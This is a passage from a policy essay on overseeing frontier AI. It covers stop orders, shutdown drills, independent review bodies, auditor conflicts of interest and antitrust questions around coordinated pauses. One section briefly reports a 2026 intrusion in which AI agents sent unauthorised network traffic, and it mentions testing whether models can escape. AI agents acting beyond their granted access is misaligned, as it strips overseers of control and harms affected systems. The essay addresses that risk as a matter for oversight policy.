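Many safety advocates think emergency powers are too weak on their own. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and more than a dozen other groups, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders asking Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards and to make independent audits mandatory (ARI 2026). Both versions of the FRONTIER Act fall short of these demands. Hashim and colleagues note that the November revision still has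 no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three newest texts.

Tamarack's case supports the advocates. Under the July text, a company can release a model even after an evaluator finds a serious flaw, if the danger isn't imminent. By the time a danger is clearly imminent, the model may already be in use.

Supporters of the July text reply that fixed standards would soon be out of date. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes private evaluators, told Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". This objection is weaker against standards that an agency can revise, as SAFE AI's design would allow.

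Other people worry more about giving officials too much power. Anthropic's draft reflects that concern in its high threshold and its use of a judge. Obernolte, according to Ripon Advance, wants regulation to keep up with AI "without undermining American innovation". People who fear losing ground to China have a stronger case against licences than against stop orders, because a licence delays every model and an emergency order should be rare. They have less reason to object to licences if the agency must approve the model or explain a refusal in writing within, say, ten days.

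The two complaints about the July FRONTIER Act can both be right, since it makes it too hard to stop a seriously flawed model for two weeks and too easy to stop a harmless one for six. A better law would raise the burden of proof with the length of the delay. A failed test could automatically delay a release for 14 days. The Commerce Secretary could extend the delay to 45 days with written reasons, subject to a judge's review within five days, and anything longer would need a court's approval. Models that passed would not need a licence, so most companies would face no delay beyond the test itself.

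A stop order works only if someone can carry it out. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence, but it's harder to establish whether anyone has tested the procedure. A company may run the same model in dozens of data centres and through several cloud providers. Congress could require a yearly drill in which each developer shuts down a copy of its model on the government's signal and reports how long it took.

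## Standing review bodies and independent evaluators

A shutdown drill proves little if the company runs, times and reports on it alone. Someone outside the company has to observe it, and someone has to identify models dangerous enough to need a stop order. Legislators usually want a permanent body for this work, but proposals tend to conflate four jobs: advising on rules, testing models, investigating accidents and auditing the regulator.

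The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 shows how much oversight jobs differ. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the agents in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. An accident investigator would examine what happened in those two months. A tester would check whether the newest model could still escape, and an adviser would ask whether California's definition of a reportable incident was too narrow. An auditor of the regulator would ask what officials knew and why they had not acted.

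If one body did all of this, it would sometimes have to judge its own work. For example, a body that had recommended California's narrow definition would have a reason to play down an accident that the definition did not cover.

### A working example of each job

Under the Climate Change Act 2008, Britain's Climate Change Committee recommends a legal limit on national emissions for each five-year period and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers can choose a different limit, but they have to publish their reasons, and they must answer each progress report by 15 October.

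Governments accepted the recommended level for all of the first six limits, but they have been much worse at meeting their targets. In 2024 the committee found credible plans for only a third of the cuts needed to reach the country's 2030 target. A duty to reply seems to work better when a minister only has to sign off on a number than when carrying out the decision takes years of spending and building.

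Setting a compute threshold is one of the easier AI decisions. A similar committee could recommend a threshold every year, and the minister would have to adopt it or explain why not. That would avoid a flaw in the FRONTIER Act, which lets an official raise the threshold but never lower it.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test models, but neither has a statute of its own. AISI had more than 100 technical staff by 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year. CAISI is much smaller, and Congress has been slow to decide its size. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee voted unanimously in June to write CAISI into law, with $20 million a year through 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew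 how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of top technical experts CAISI could hire.

CAISI's independence has weakened. The head of NIST took over as acting director in July (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent head in November, when ABC News, citing two former officials, reported that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes. The ABC report contrasted AI testing with car safety testing, in which a federal agency crashes cars and publishes the data.

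The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and issues recommendations. The Transportation Secretary must respond within 90 days to each recommendation made to the department and give reasons for any refusal. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted about four in five of its recommendations. That is a good record for a body that can't order anyone to adopt them, although the board decides what counts as adoption and probably avoids recommending changes that can't be made.

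Adoption can also take decades. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board began recommending systems that brake a train automatically. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

American law bars lawyers from using the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, a rule that would work especially well for AI companies. Lawyers can still get the underlying facts in other ways, but an engineer has less reason to fear that a frank interview will cost her employer money.

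The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) comes closest to auditing a regulator. Its five members, from both parties, can read classified files and judge whether US intelligence agencies respect civil liberties. In 2014 it concluded that the government's bulk collection of phone records had no sound legal basis, and reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme the next year. A similar board for AI could check how officials used a classified test of frontier models, or whether they applied stop orders fairly.

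In January 2025, President Trump removed two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) around the time its chair was due to leave. That left one Republican member, and the board needs three members for a quorum. According to The Record, the board could no longer open or close projects, though its staff could continue work that members had already approved.

The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) kept publishing reports after Beth Williams became the board's only remaining member. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes their April report on Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. The staff praised the programme shortly before it was due to expire and suggested that the FBI might be searching the data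 for Americans too rarely. Those searches had fallen from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. One critic called it "a BethCLOB report". A spokesperson replied that the staff were following rules the full board had adopted in October 2024.

The staff may have been right about the FBI. But when the full board studied the same programme in 2023, it split 3 to 2, with Williams in the minority, and the majority wanted a court to approve searches for information about Americans. By 2026 the members who might have disagreed were gone, so readers could not tell whether the board's view had changed because of new evidence or only because its membership had changed.

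Losing a watchdog can affect people who never dealt with it directly. Travis LeBlanc, one of the members dismissed from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, was concerned about an agreement that lets companies move Europeans' personal data to the United States, Just Security reported. European assurances under the agreement relied substantially on the board's independent reporting. Foreign governments that relied on an American AI evaluator would face the same risk.

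### What makes a body independent

A review body's independence depends on who appoints and can remove its leaders, how long they serve, who controls its budget, what information it can access, whether it can publish its findings, and whether anyone has to respond to them.

| | Climate Change Committee | AISI | CAISI | National Transportation Safety Board | PCLOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own statute | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
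| Appointment | UK and devolved ministers | The government | The administration | President and Senate | President and Senate |
| Removal | On grounds listed in the act | Ordinary civil service rules | By the administration | Only for cause on paper, in doubt since June 2026 | Disputed in court |
| Term | Set at appointment | None in law | None in law | Five years | Six years |
| Money | Government departments | Its department | Congress, through NIST | Congress | Congress |
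| Access | Mostly public data | By companies' consent | By companies' consent | Subpoena | Classified files |
| Right to publish | Yes | No legal guarantee | No legal guarantee | Yes | Yes, apart from secrets |
| Duty to reply | The government, every year | None | None | Transportation Secretary, within 90 days | None |

A single weakness can disable an otherwise strong review body. PCLOB had excellent access and its members had long terms, but it stopped functioning as a board within a month because a president could remove them. A government can also weaken a body by leaving posts vacant. The Climate Change Committee went about two years without a permanent chair after Lord Deben left in 2023. A law can reduce that problem by letting members stay until their successors take office.

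Industry funding is less of a threat to an evaluator's independence if companies can't withhold it. Britain's financial regulators are funded by fees from the firms they supervise, and a bank has to pay even if it dislikes a finding. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". They also cite NASA, which has separate teams check software that could endanger astronauts. Those teams make their own technical judgements and have their own managers and budget, because a tester who is free to reach any conclusion may still hesitate to report a problem if her boss runs the project.

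A review body's right to publish is more effective when ministers must respond to its reports, because otherwise they can wait for press coverage to fade. Voters also need to see the reports to judge the responses.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and American agencies

On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court removed the main legal protection Congress had given independent regulators. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission. The law allowed a president to dismiss her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed her without alleging any of these, telling her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

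The Court sided with the president, 6 to 3. It reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that officials who use this power must answer to him, which they do only if he can dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, judges companies in its own hearings and sues them in court, all of which the Court considered executive. The Court therefore overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected the commission's members.

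The three dissenting justices replied that the Constitution does not specifically address removing officials, and that independent agencies had been accepted in practice for more than a century. They also asked why the Federal Reserve should be exempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reads a companion case as upholding the central bank's protections because of its "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as a narrow one about the administration's failure to let a governor argue her case. A new AI agency would have no such tradition to rely on under either reading.

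If Congress now created an AI commission that could license models or issue stop orders, the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will. A fixed term would set the date when a replacement was due, but it would not prevent an earlier dismissal. This mainly affects people who hoped for a commission more independent of the president. It has less effect on the bills before Congress, which mostly give the power to cabinet secretaries, whom presidents could always dismiss.

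The ruling leaves more room to protect bodies that only study and report. The Court said that an agency which exercises "no part of the executive power" need not fall under the rule, but it declined to define exactly where that power ends. A body that tested models with companies' consent and published the results would have a decent argument for protection from the president. That argument would get weaker if Congress let the body enter a laboratory without consent or fine a developer. Giving an evaluator more power over companies therefore makes it harder for Congress to protect it from the president.

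The lawsuit over the PCLOB dismissals may show how far Congress can limit removals from bodies that review the government rather than regulate private companies. A district court ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that decision during the appeal, and Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025) record in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* that the judges then put the case on hold to wait for *Slaughter*. James (2026) was still urging the court to protect the board in November 2026, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, and noted that the case could affect other agencies. However, PCLOB's statute has no explicit limit on removal, so the court could decide the case without saying much about what Congress may do.

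Congress can still slow a president down. The Congressional Research Service lists several options, including requiring a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts. A supermajority rule on a commission divided between the parties would require at least one member from the president's opposition to agree. But the agency may then act slowly or not at all.

A quorum rule makes sense for a commission that can halt a company's product, because it prevents one official from acting alone. It suits a watchdog much less well, because a president can easily silence the body by removing enough members to leave it without a quorum, as happened to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. A law could instead let each remaining member of a watchdog publish under their own name, and require every report to state how many seats were empty.

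Congress could also place the regulator's auditor in the legislative branch. The head of the Government Accountability Office serves a 15-year term, and the president can't dismiss him. Under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), Congress can't give that office the job of carrying out laws, so the office couldn't issue a stop order. But it could check every year how CAISI chose which models to test, what CAISI found and whether anyone acted on the findings. State agencies have more freedom because *Slaughter* concerns the president's power over federal officials, so New York could still protect the head of its new AI office from dismissal.

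### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act gives outside scientists a formal way to start an inquiry. The European Commission selects a panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI companies. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons for the suspicion. The AI Office can then demand documents or evaluate the model.

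No qualified alert appears to have become public by early December 2026, so it is too early to say whether the power works, but its design has two weaknesses. First, the panel can't demand information from a company itself and can only ask the Commission to do so. Scientists who rely on public information may learn about an incident no sooner than everyone else. Second, under the Act the Commission "may" act on an alert, but it doesn't have to. It would help to require the Commission to answer in writing within, say, 30 days. British ministers are already required to answer the Climate Change Committee.

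Even so, the panel fills a gap. Its 60 scientists have a formal channel for raising alerts, which makes it harder for a minister or commissioner to ignore a problem. An alert only starts a review, so a false alarm would do little harm.

### A body to judge companies' answers

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a body that would not test models at all. It would judge how well companies answered three questions about who controls them:

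1. Which person in the company can stop a model, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that choice, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the company do if AI starts producing new AI too quickly for people to review?

An adequate answer would need a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop procedure that the company has used or tested under independent observation. A company that had never tested its stop procedure could still pass if it admitted this.

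A developer's statement that "our safety leadership carefully reviews every major release" would fail because it doesn't say who can halt work, since when, how many decisions changed after a challenge, or whether an outsider has watched a test of the halt. ALonger statement would pass if it said that Maria Okafor, the developer's head of safety, has been able to halt any training run since 1 March, that she reviewed 40 decisions and six changed after someone challenged them, and that no outsider has yet watched a test of the halt. Readers would then know to ask about outside testing.

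The review body would have five to seven members, none from a company or fund it judges. They would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. A levy on participating AI companies and investors would fund the body. No contributor would provide more than 20% of the budget, so the body would need at least five contributors, and the cap would limit the loss if an angry one left. A company would see the body's judgement of it before publication, and the body would print the company's response unchanged. The body would publish updates every six months. If no company or investor took part within two years, it would dissolve itself and announce that it had done so.

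Among other measures, it would compare how long each generation of models takes to build with how long an independent team takes to check it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that neither figure measures safety, since a long review can still be a bad one. But if building time fell from nine months to four while checking still took five, the next generation would be ready before the team had finished checking the previous one.

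The proposal would cost little and could start without a new law. It would also have quickly shown how vague many of the safety frameworks scored by Stelling and colleagues were. However, it assesses whether an answer is specific, not whether the arrangement is good. A company could name a person, a date and a number, test its stop in front of witnesses, and still set the threshold for using it so high that nobody ever would. Participation is voluntary, and the members would not answer to any elected official. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

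A legislature could fix much of this by using the same questions. A parliamentary committee could put them to every frontier developer once a year, publish the replies and call the companies with the worst replies to a hearing. It would need only a few staff to apply the four requirements, because doing so doesn't involve testing a model.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by Britain's former prime minister, has argued for a UK institute that studies and tests AI without regulating it and operates at arm's length from ministers. Companies may share more with scientists who can't punish them, and distance from ministers would make it harder to suppress inconvenient results. AISI is already non-regulatory, but it is not at arm's length from ministers, as its move between departments in July 2026 showed.

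A non-regulatory institute doesn't have to depend on companies' goodwill. The National Transportation Safety Board can issue subpoenas but can't punish airlines, and airlines cooperate with it. Parliament could give AISI a legal right to see models, a duty to publish and a guaranteed reply from ministers, and leave any penalties to a regulator. Companies might be a little less friendly to AISI, but Parliament would no longer have to worry about the institute losing access altogether.

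### Who should employ the evaluators

Civil servants, staff of licensed private firms, or assessors placed inside AI companies could do the safety testing. Each arrangement has its own conflict of interest, and the bills in Congress combine them in different ways.

Government staff don't depend on a developer for their income, but they do depend on politicians, who may want good news about a favoured company or an important technology. CAISI also has a mixed role. NIST describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, which sounds more like a helpful partner than an examiner. It can be both, but developers may be less willing to invite it to test their models if it publishes an embarrassing report.

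Private evaluation firms can pay more than governments and grow faster. But if developers choose their evaluators, the firms have a reason to be lenient to win business. Licensing doesn't prevent this unless the licensing agency regularly checks the firms' work and removes those that are too lenient.

Assessors can see much more when they work inside a company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside testing has dealt with finished or nearly finished models, while many of the risks depend on how a company uses and supervises AI internally. METR has carried out two small pilots. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the intrusion, with limited access and too few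 people for the amount of material.

Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details but not unflattering conclusions, and the evaluator would say whether the removals mattered. This last rule is valuable because it lets readers know when something important is missing, as they did when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its October assessment.

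Rosenbacke and colleagues object that working inside a company gives evaluators access but no authority over it. Bank supervisors have both. The bank can't stop paying them, and they can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give AI supervisors a similar power to halt a short, published list of actions, at first by contract and eventually by law. A contract probably wouldn't survive a serious dispute, as they more or less admit, because a company facing an expensive halt could withdraw from it.

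A supervisor with the power to stop something may not use it. The Swiss financial supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used the strongest of its broad powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. A law should therefore require supervisors to record the serious warnings they decided not to act on, and let an auditor read those records.

Evaluators who work inside a company also find it hard to criticise colleagues they eat lunch with, especially if they hope to join the company later. Rotating evaluators and banning them from taking a job there for a year or two would help. The danger is greatest when the company itself employs the evaluators. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing staff do much of the certification work on Boeing's own aircraft. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the staff who responded reported undue pressure.

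### When the audited company pays

Suppose an audit firm earns $20 million a year, $8 million of it from one AI developer. If it reports that the developer skipped a promised test, it may lose 40% of its income. If it calls the omission a minor deviation, it will probably keep the client, and perhaps nobody will ever check. Many audit findings are judgement calls, so even an honest firm under this pressure will tend to give its client the benefit of the doubt.

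In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts, and Andersen did not survive the scandal. Congress then created a board to inspect audit firms and banned those firms from selling most other services to companies they audit, but companies still pay their own auditors.

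The best evidence on what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their own auditors comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. The plants chose the auditors and often paid them less than proper measurements would have cost.

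The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year randomised trial of 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the trial made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover honest work.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
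- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. At least 52 of every 59 violators therefore received a clean report. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, where an auditor would put them if she wanted a plant to pass without attracting attention.

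Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a violation as compliance. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest in the plants where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a moderate drop relative to the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

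### How far Gujarat applies to AI

The trial is very relevant to one part of AI oversight, checking whether a company did what it promised. A second auditor can check whether two laboratories tested a model before release, just as one can remeasure the dust in a chimney. Illinois will require audits of this kind from 2028, but companies will choose their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. The six signatories of the White House accord must hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and those auditors will have the same conflict.

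Paying evaluators when their results match a repeat test is less suited to judging whether a model is dangerous than to measuring pollution. When an engineer repeats a pollution measurement, everyone accepts the result as roughly right. Two good evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model would help a terrorist, and paying them to agree might reward caution or groupthink instead of accuracy. It would make more sense to have a second team repeat a sample of the tests and publish any large differences, without tying pay to them.

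Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models and not many more organisations could assess them well. If three evaluators share six developers, a developer will soon get the same evaluator again, so random assignment protects less. Some evaluators will also have conflicts of interest because they have worked for a developer or taken its money, which shrinks the pool further.

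Because the trial made its changes as a package, it can't show which of them had the most effect. A legislature that adopted only the central fund, for example, might get much weaker results. The factories cut their pollution because a regulator that could close them was reading more accurate reports. Under the White House accord, even an honest auditor's report would go to a committee of the company's board, which might do nothing.

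A reasonable version for AI would keep as much of the package as possible. Developers would pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue. A public agency would assign each developer an evaluator for two years at a time, chosen by lot from those without a conflict of interest. It would also have another team repeat perhaps a fifth of the checks. If six developers paid an average of $5 million a year, the fund would receive $30 million a year, three times CAISI's current budget. A developer could object to an evaluator on security grounds, but it would have to give the agency its reasons and could not choose the replacement.

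Companies will say that random assignment forces them to open their most valuable secrets to an auditor they didn't choose. That is a serious drawback, and strict vetting would only partly reduce it. But letting the Gujarat plants choose their own auditors was a large part of the problem there. Illinois's first audits don't begin until 2028, which leaves enough time to add random assignment and repeat checks to its law.

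## Fitting safety rules with competition policy

Audits, outside tests and waiting periods all take money or time, so opponents often say that they harm competition. Competition here can mean rivalry between companies or between countries, and a measure can help one while hurting the other. Competition policy, which includes antitrust law, protects rivalry between companies, because customers get better and cheaper products when they can take their business elsewhere. Politicians who talk about competing with China mean rivalry between countries.

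| Measure | Rivalry between American companies | The American lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to protect models from theft | Hurts slightly, because security costs weigh most on small developers | Helps, because copying becomes harder |
| Duty on a dominant company to open its systems to rivals | Helps | Could hurt, if foreign companies get the same access |
| Merger of two leading developers | Hurts | Could help by pooling chips, or hurt by removing pressure to improve |
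| Waiting period for every American developer | Mostly preserves the existing ranking | Hurts, unless China slows down too |

Five U.S. senators led by Mitt Romney proposed the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill stated that new safety requirements should "not bar new entrants" and that American companies should keep an advantage over foreign adversaries.

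### Compliance costs and size thresholds

Suppose a safety law costs each developer $5 million a year for an audit, outside tests and staff to handle the paperwork. That would be 25% of revenue for a startup with $20 million in revenue, but 0.025% for a rival with $20 billion. The larger company probably has more models to test, but even if its bill were ten times as high, it would pay only 0.25% of its revenue.

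Under the $500 million revenue threshold that California, New York and Illinois use, Finch pays nothing, so the law no longer gives Condor an advantage. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because Finch could raise $2 billion from investors and train a frontier model before it had sold much.

A revenue threshold also gives growing companies a reason to stay small. If a developer earning $495 million signs a $10 million contract that yields $3 million in profit but triggers $5 million in compliance costs, it ends the first year $2 million worse off. Charging developers in proportion to their revenue, through a common fund for evaluators, would avoid this jump in costs.

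A compute threshold follows the technology more closely, and it also limits the relative burden, because big training runs are expensive. Suppose a rented chip costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The cost of a run at the American threshold is then:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours ≈ $139 million

Spending $5 million on compliance adds less than 4% to that cost. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs only about $14 million, so the same spending adds 36%.

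This is why the exact threshold matters so much to startups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports on an October post by David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, about Anthropic's draft bill, which classified models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he warned that the threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He will probably be right as chips get cheaper. But better training methods also make smaller models more dangerous, so a higher threshold could leave some dangerous models outside the rules.

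In comments to California's expert group, LawAI defended compute thresholds by comparing them to speed limits, which have to be set somewhere even though nothing special happens at 66 miles an hour. Legislators can make the exact number less important by using two thresholds. Above 10²⁵ operations, a developer might only have to register, report incidents and let the government test its model. Audits and embedded evaluators could be required above 10²⁶, or whenever a smaller model failed a test.

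Government testing would also spare new companies the cost of hiring an evaluator. In its marked-up copy of OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology questions the plan to build a private assessment industry from scratch. It suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

### The charge of regulatory capture

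Even a well-chosen threshold leaves open the question of who wrote the rule. Sacks called Dario Amodei's November plan for AI legislation "regulatory capture", and had made a related complaint in September. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks wanted the two companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and that he preferred product liability to government approvals.

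Critics worry that a leading company can use safety rules to keep rivals out. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares this to established drug companies designing an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. Some people who favour regulation share the concern. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and was preparing to go public.

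In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded the plan, Amodei (2026) wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This gives the critics some support, because the leading company would stay ahead if every company slowed down equally.

His defenders reply that Anthropic did not wait for a law before accepting some of these duties. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that the company has already begun working with embedded evaluators, and that it has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. His defenders also argue that a wait after each big improvement falls hardest on whichever company improves most, and that many people with no AI products to sell want stricter rules than Anthropic does, including the consumer and family groups that wrote to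 the Senate in September.

Legislators can check the effects of each provision, which matter more than Anthropic's motives. The charge of regulatory capture is strongest against rules that impose fixed costs on developers far below the frontier, such as a full audit for every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It is much weaker against a power to block risky training, because Anthropic would have as much reason to fear that power as any other developer.

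Capture can also produce laws that are too weak. Sacks thought Anthropic's October draft covered too many companies, while Shakeel Hashim of Transformer thought the draft made dangerous models too hard to stop. Both could be right, since a dominant company would do best under a law that required a lot of paperwork but led to few stop orders.

Sacks's alternative, liability, is easier on startups because a company pays only if it causes harm, but it is too weak a deterrent against catastrophes. The EU is using liability alongside its AI Act, with strict product liability rules that start on 9 December 2026.

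### When rivals agree to slow down

Another problem with Sacks's advice to slow down without conditions is that a company acting alone may fall behind. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish little else. A joint pause might work better, but it might also be illegal.

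Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds of agreement without this weighing, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output. A promise among rivals to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

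Safety may not be a defence even if a court weighs the effects. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for customers. A court might treat frontier AI differently, because most potential victims of a catastrophe aren't customers. But Felstead doubts that a company's lawyers would want to go through years of litigation to find out.

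The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead considers several versions:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause. The antitrust risk is low, but so is the chance that everyone stops.
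- Each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still keeps another company's product off the market.
- The companies promise each other to pause. A court might condemn this without weighing its benefits.

Firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would help make a pause credible, but they are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

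A lawsuit is now testing part of this. Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but object to an agreement to do so, which they say reduces the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

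The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, seeks triple damages and an injunction. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow government waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a law. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

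The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that the companies agreed to slow down. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough to support a claim of conspiracy. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs than the essays, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something, which may be hard because METR found in November that progress was still speeding up. Even so, the suit could discourage cooperation while it lasts.

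Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Some senators had tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). From the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

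Antitrust experts are mostly unenthusiastic about an exemption too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel in November whether safety cooperation needed special protection. The most common answer was that it needed official guidance but no exemption. One expert recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another feared that if safety could excuse a restraint on competition, companies would soon offer other social goals as excuses. At least one was open to an exemption, and one thought it would be better to regulate AI directly. The Chamber is a business lobby and didn't name the experts, so the panel is a rough guide to professional opinion.

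Several of them recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The department can do this quickly when it wants to. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it and the FTC promised to answer health-related requests within seven days. But such a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' suit. An American waiver would not bind European regulators either, and *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes that companies have no European authority to ask for one. The EU ended its system of advance approvals in 2004, and companies now mostly have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful.

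Much safety work probably needs no antitrust waiver. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room than the debate over waivers suggests. In 2014, for example, the two antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Two developers that warn each other about a way to bypass safeguards are doing something similar. The legal risk arises when they discuss whose model will come out first. The agencies could draw this distinction in their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they last issued in 2000 and were updating in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

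### How competition and safety policy can help each other

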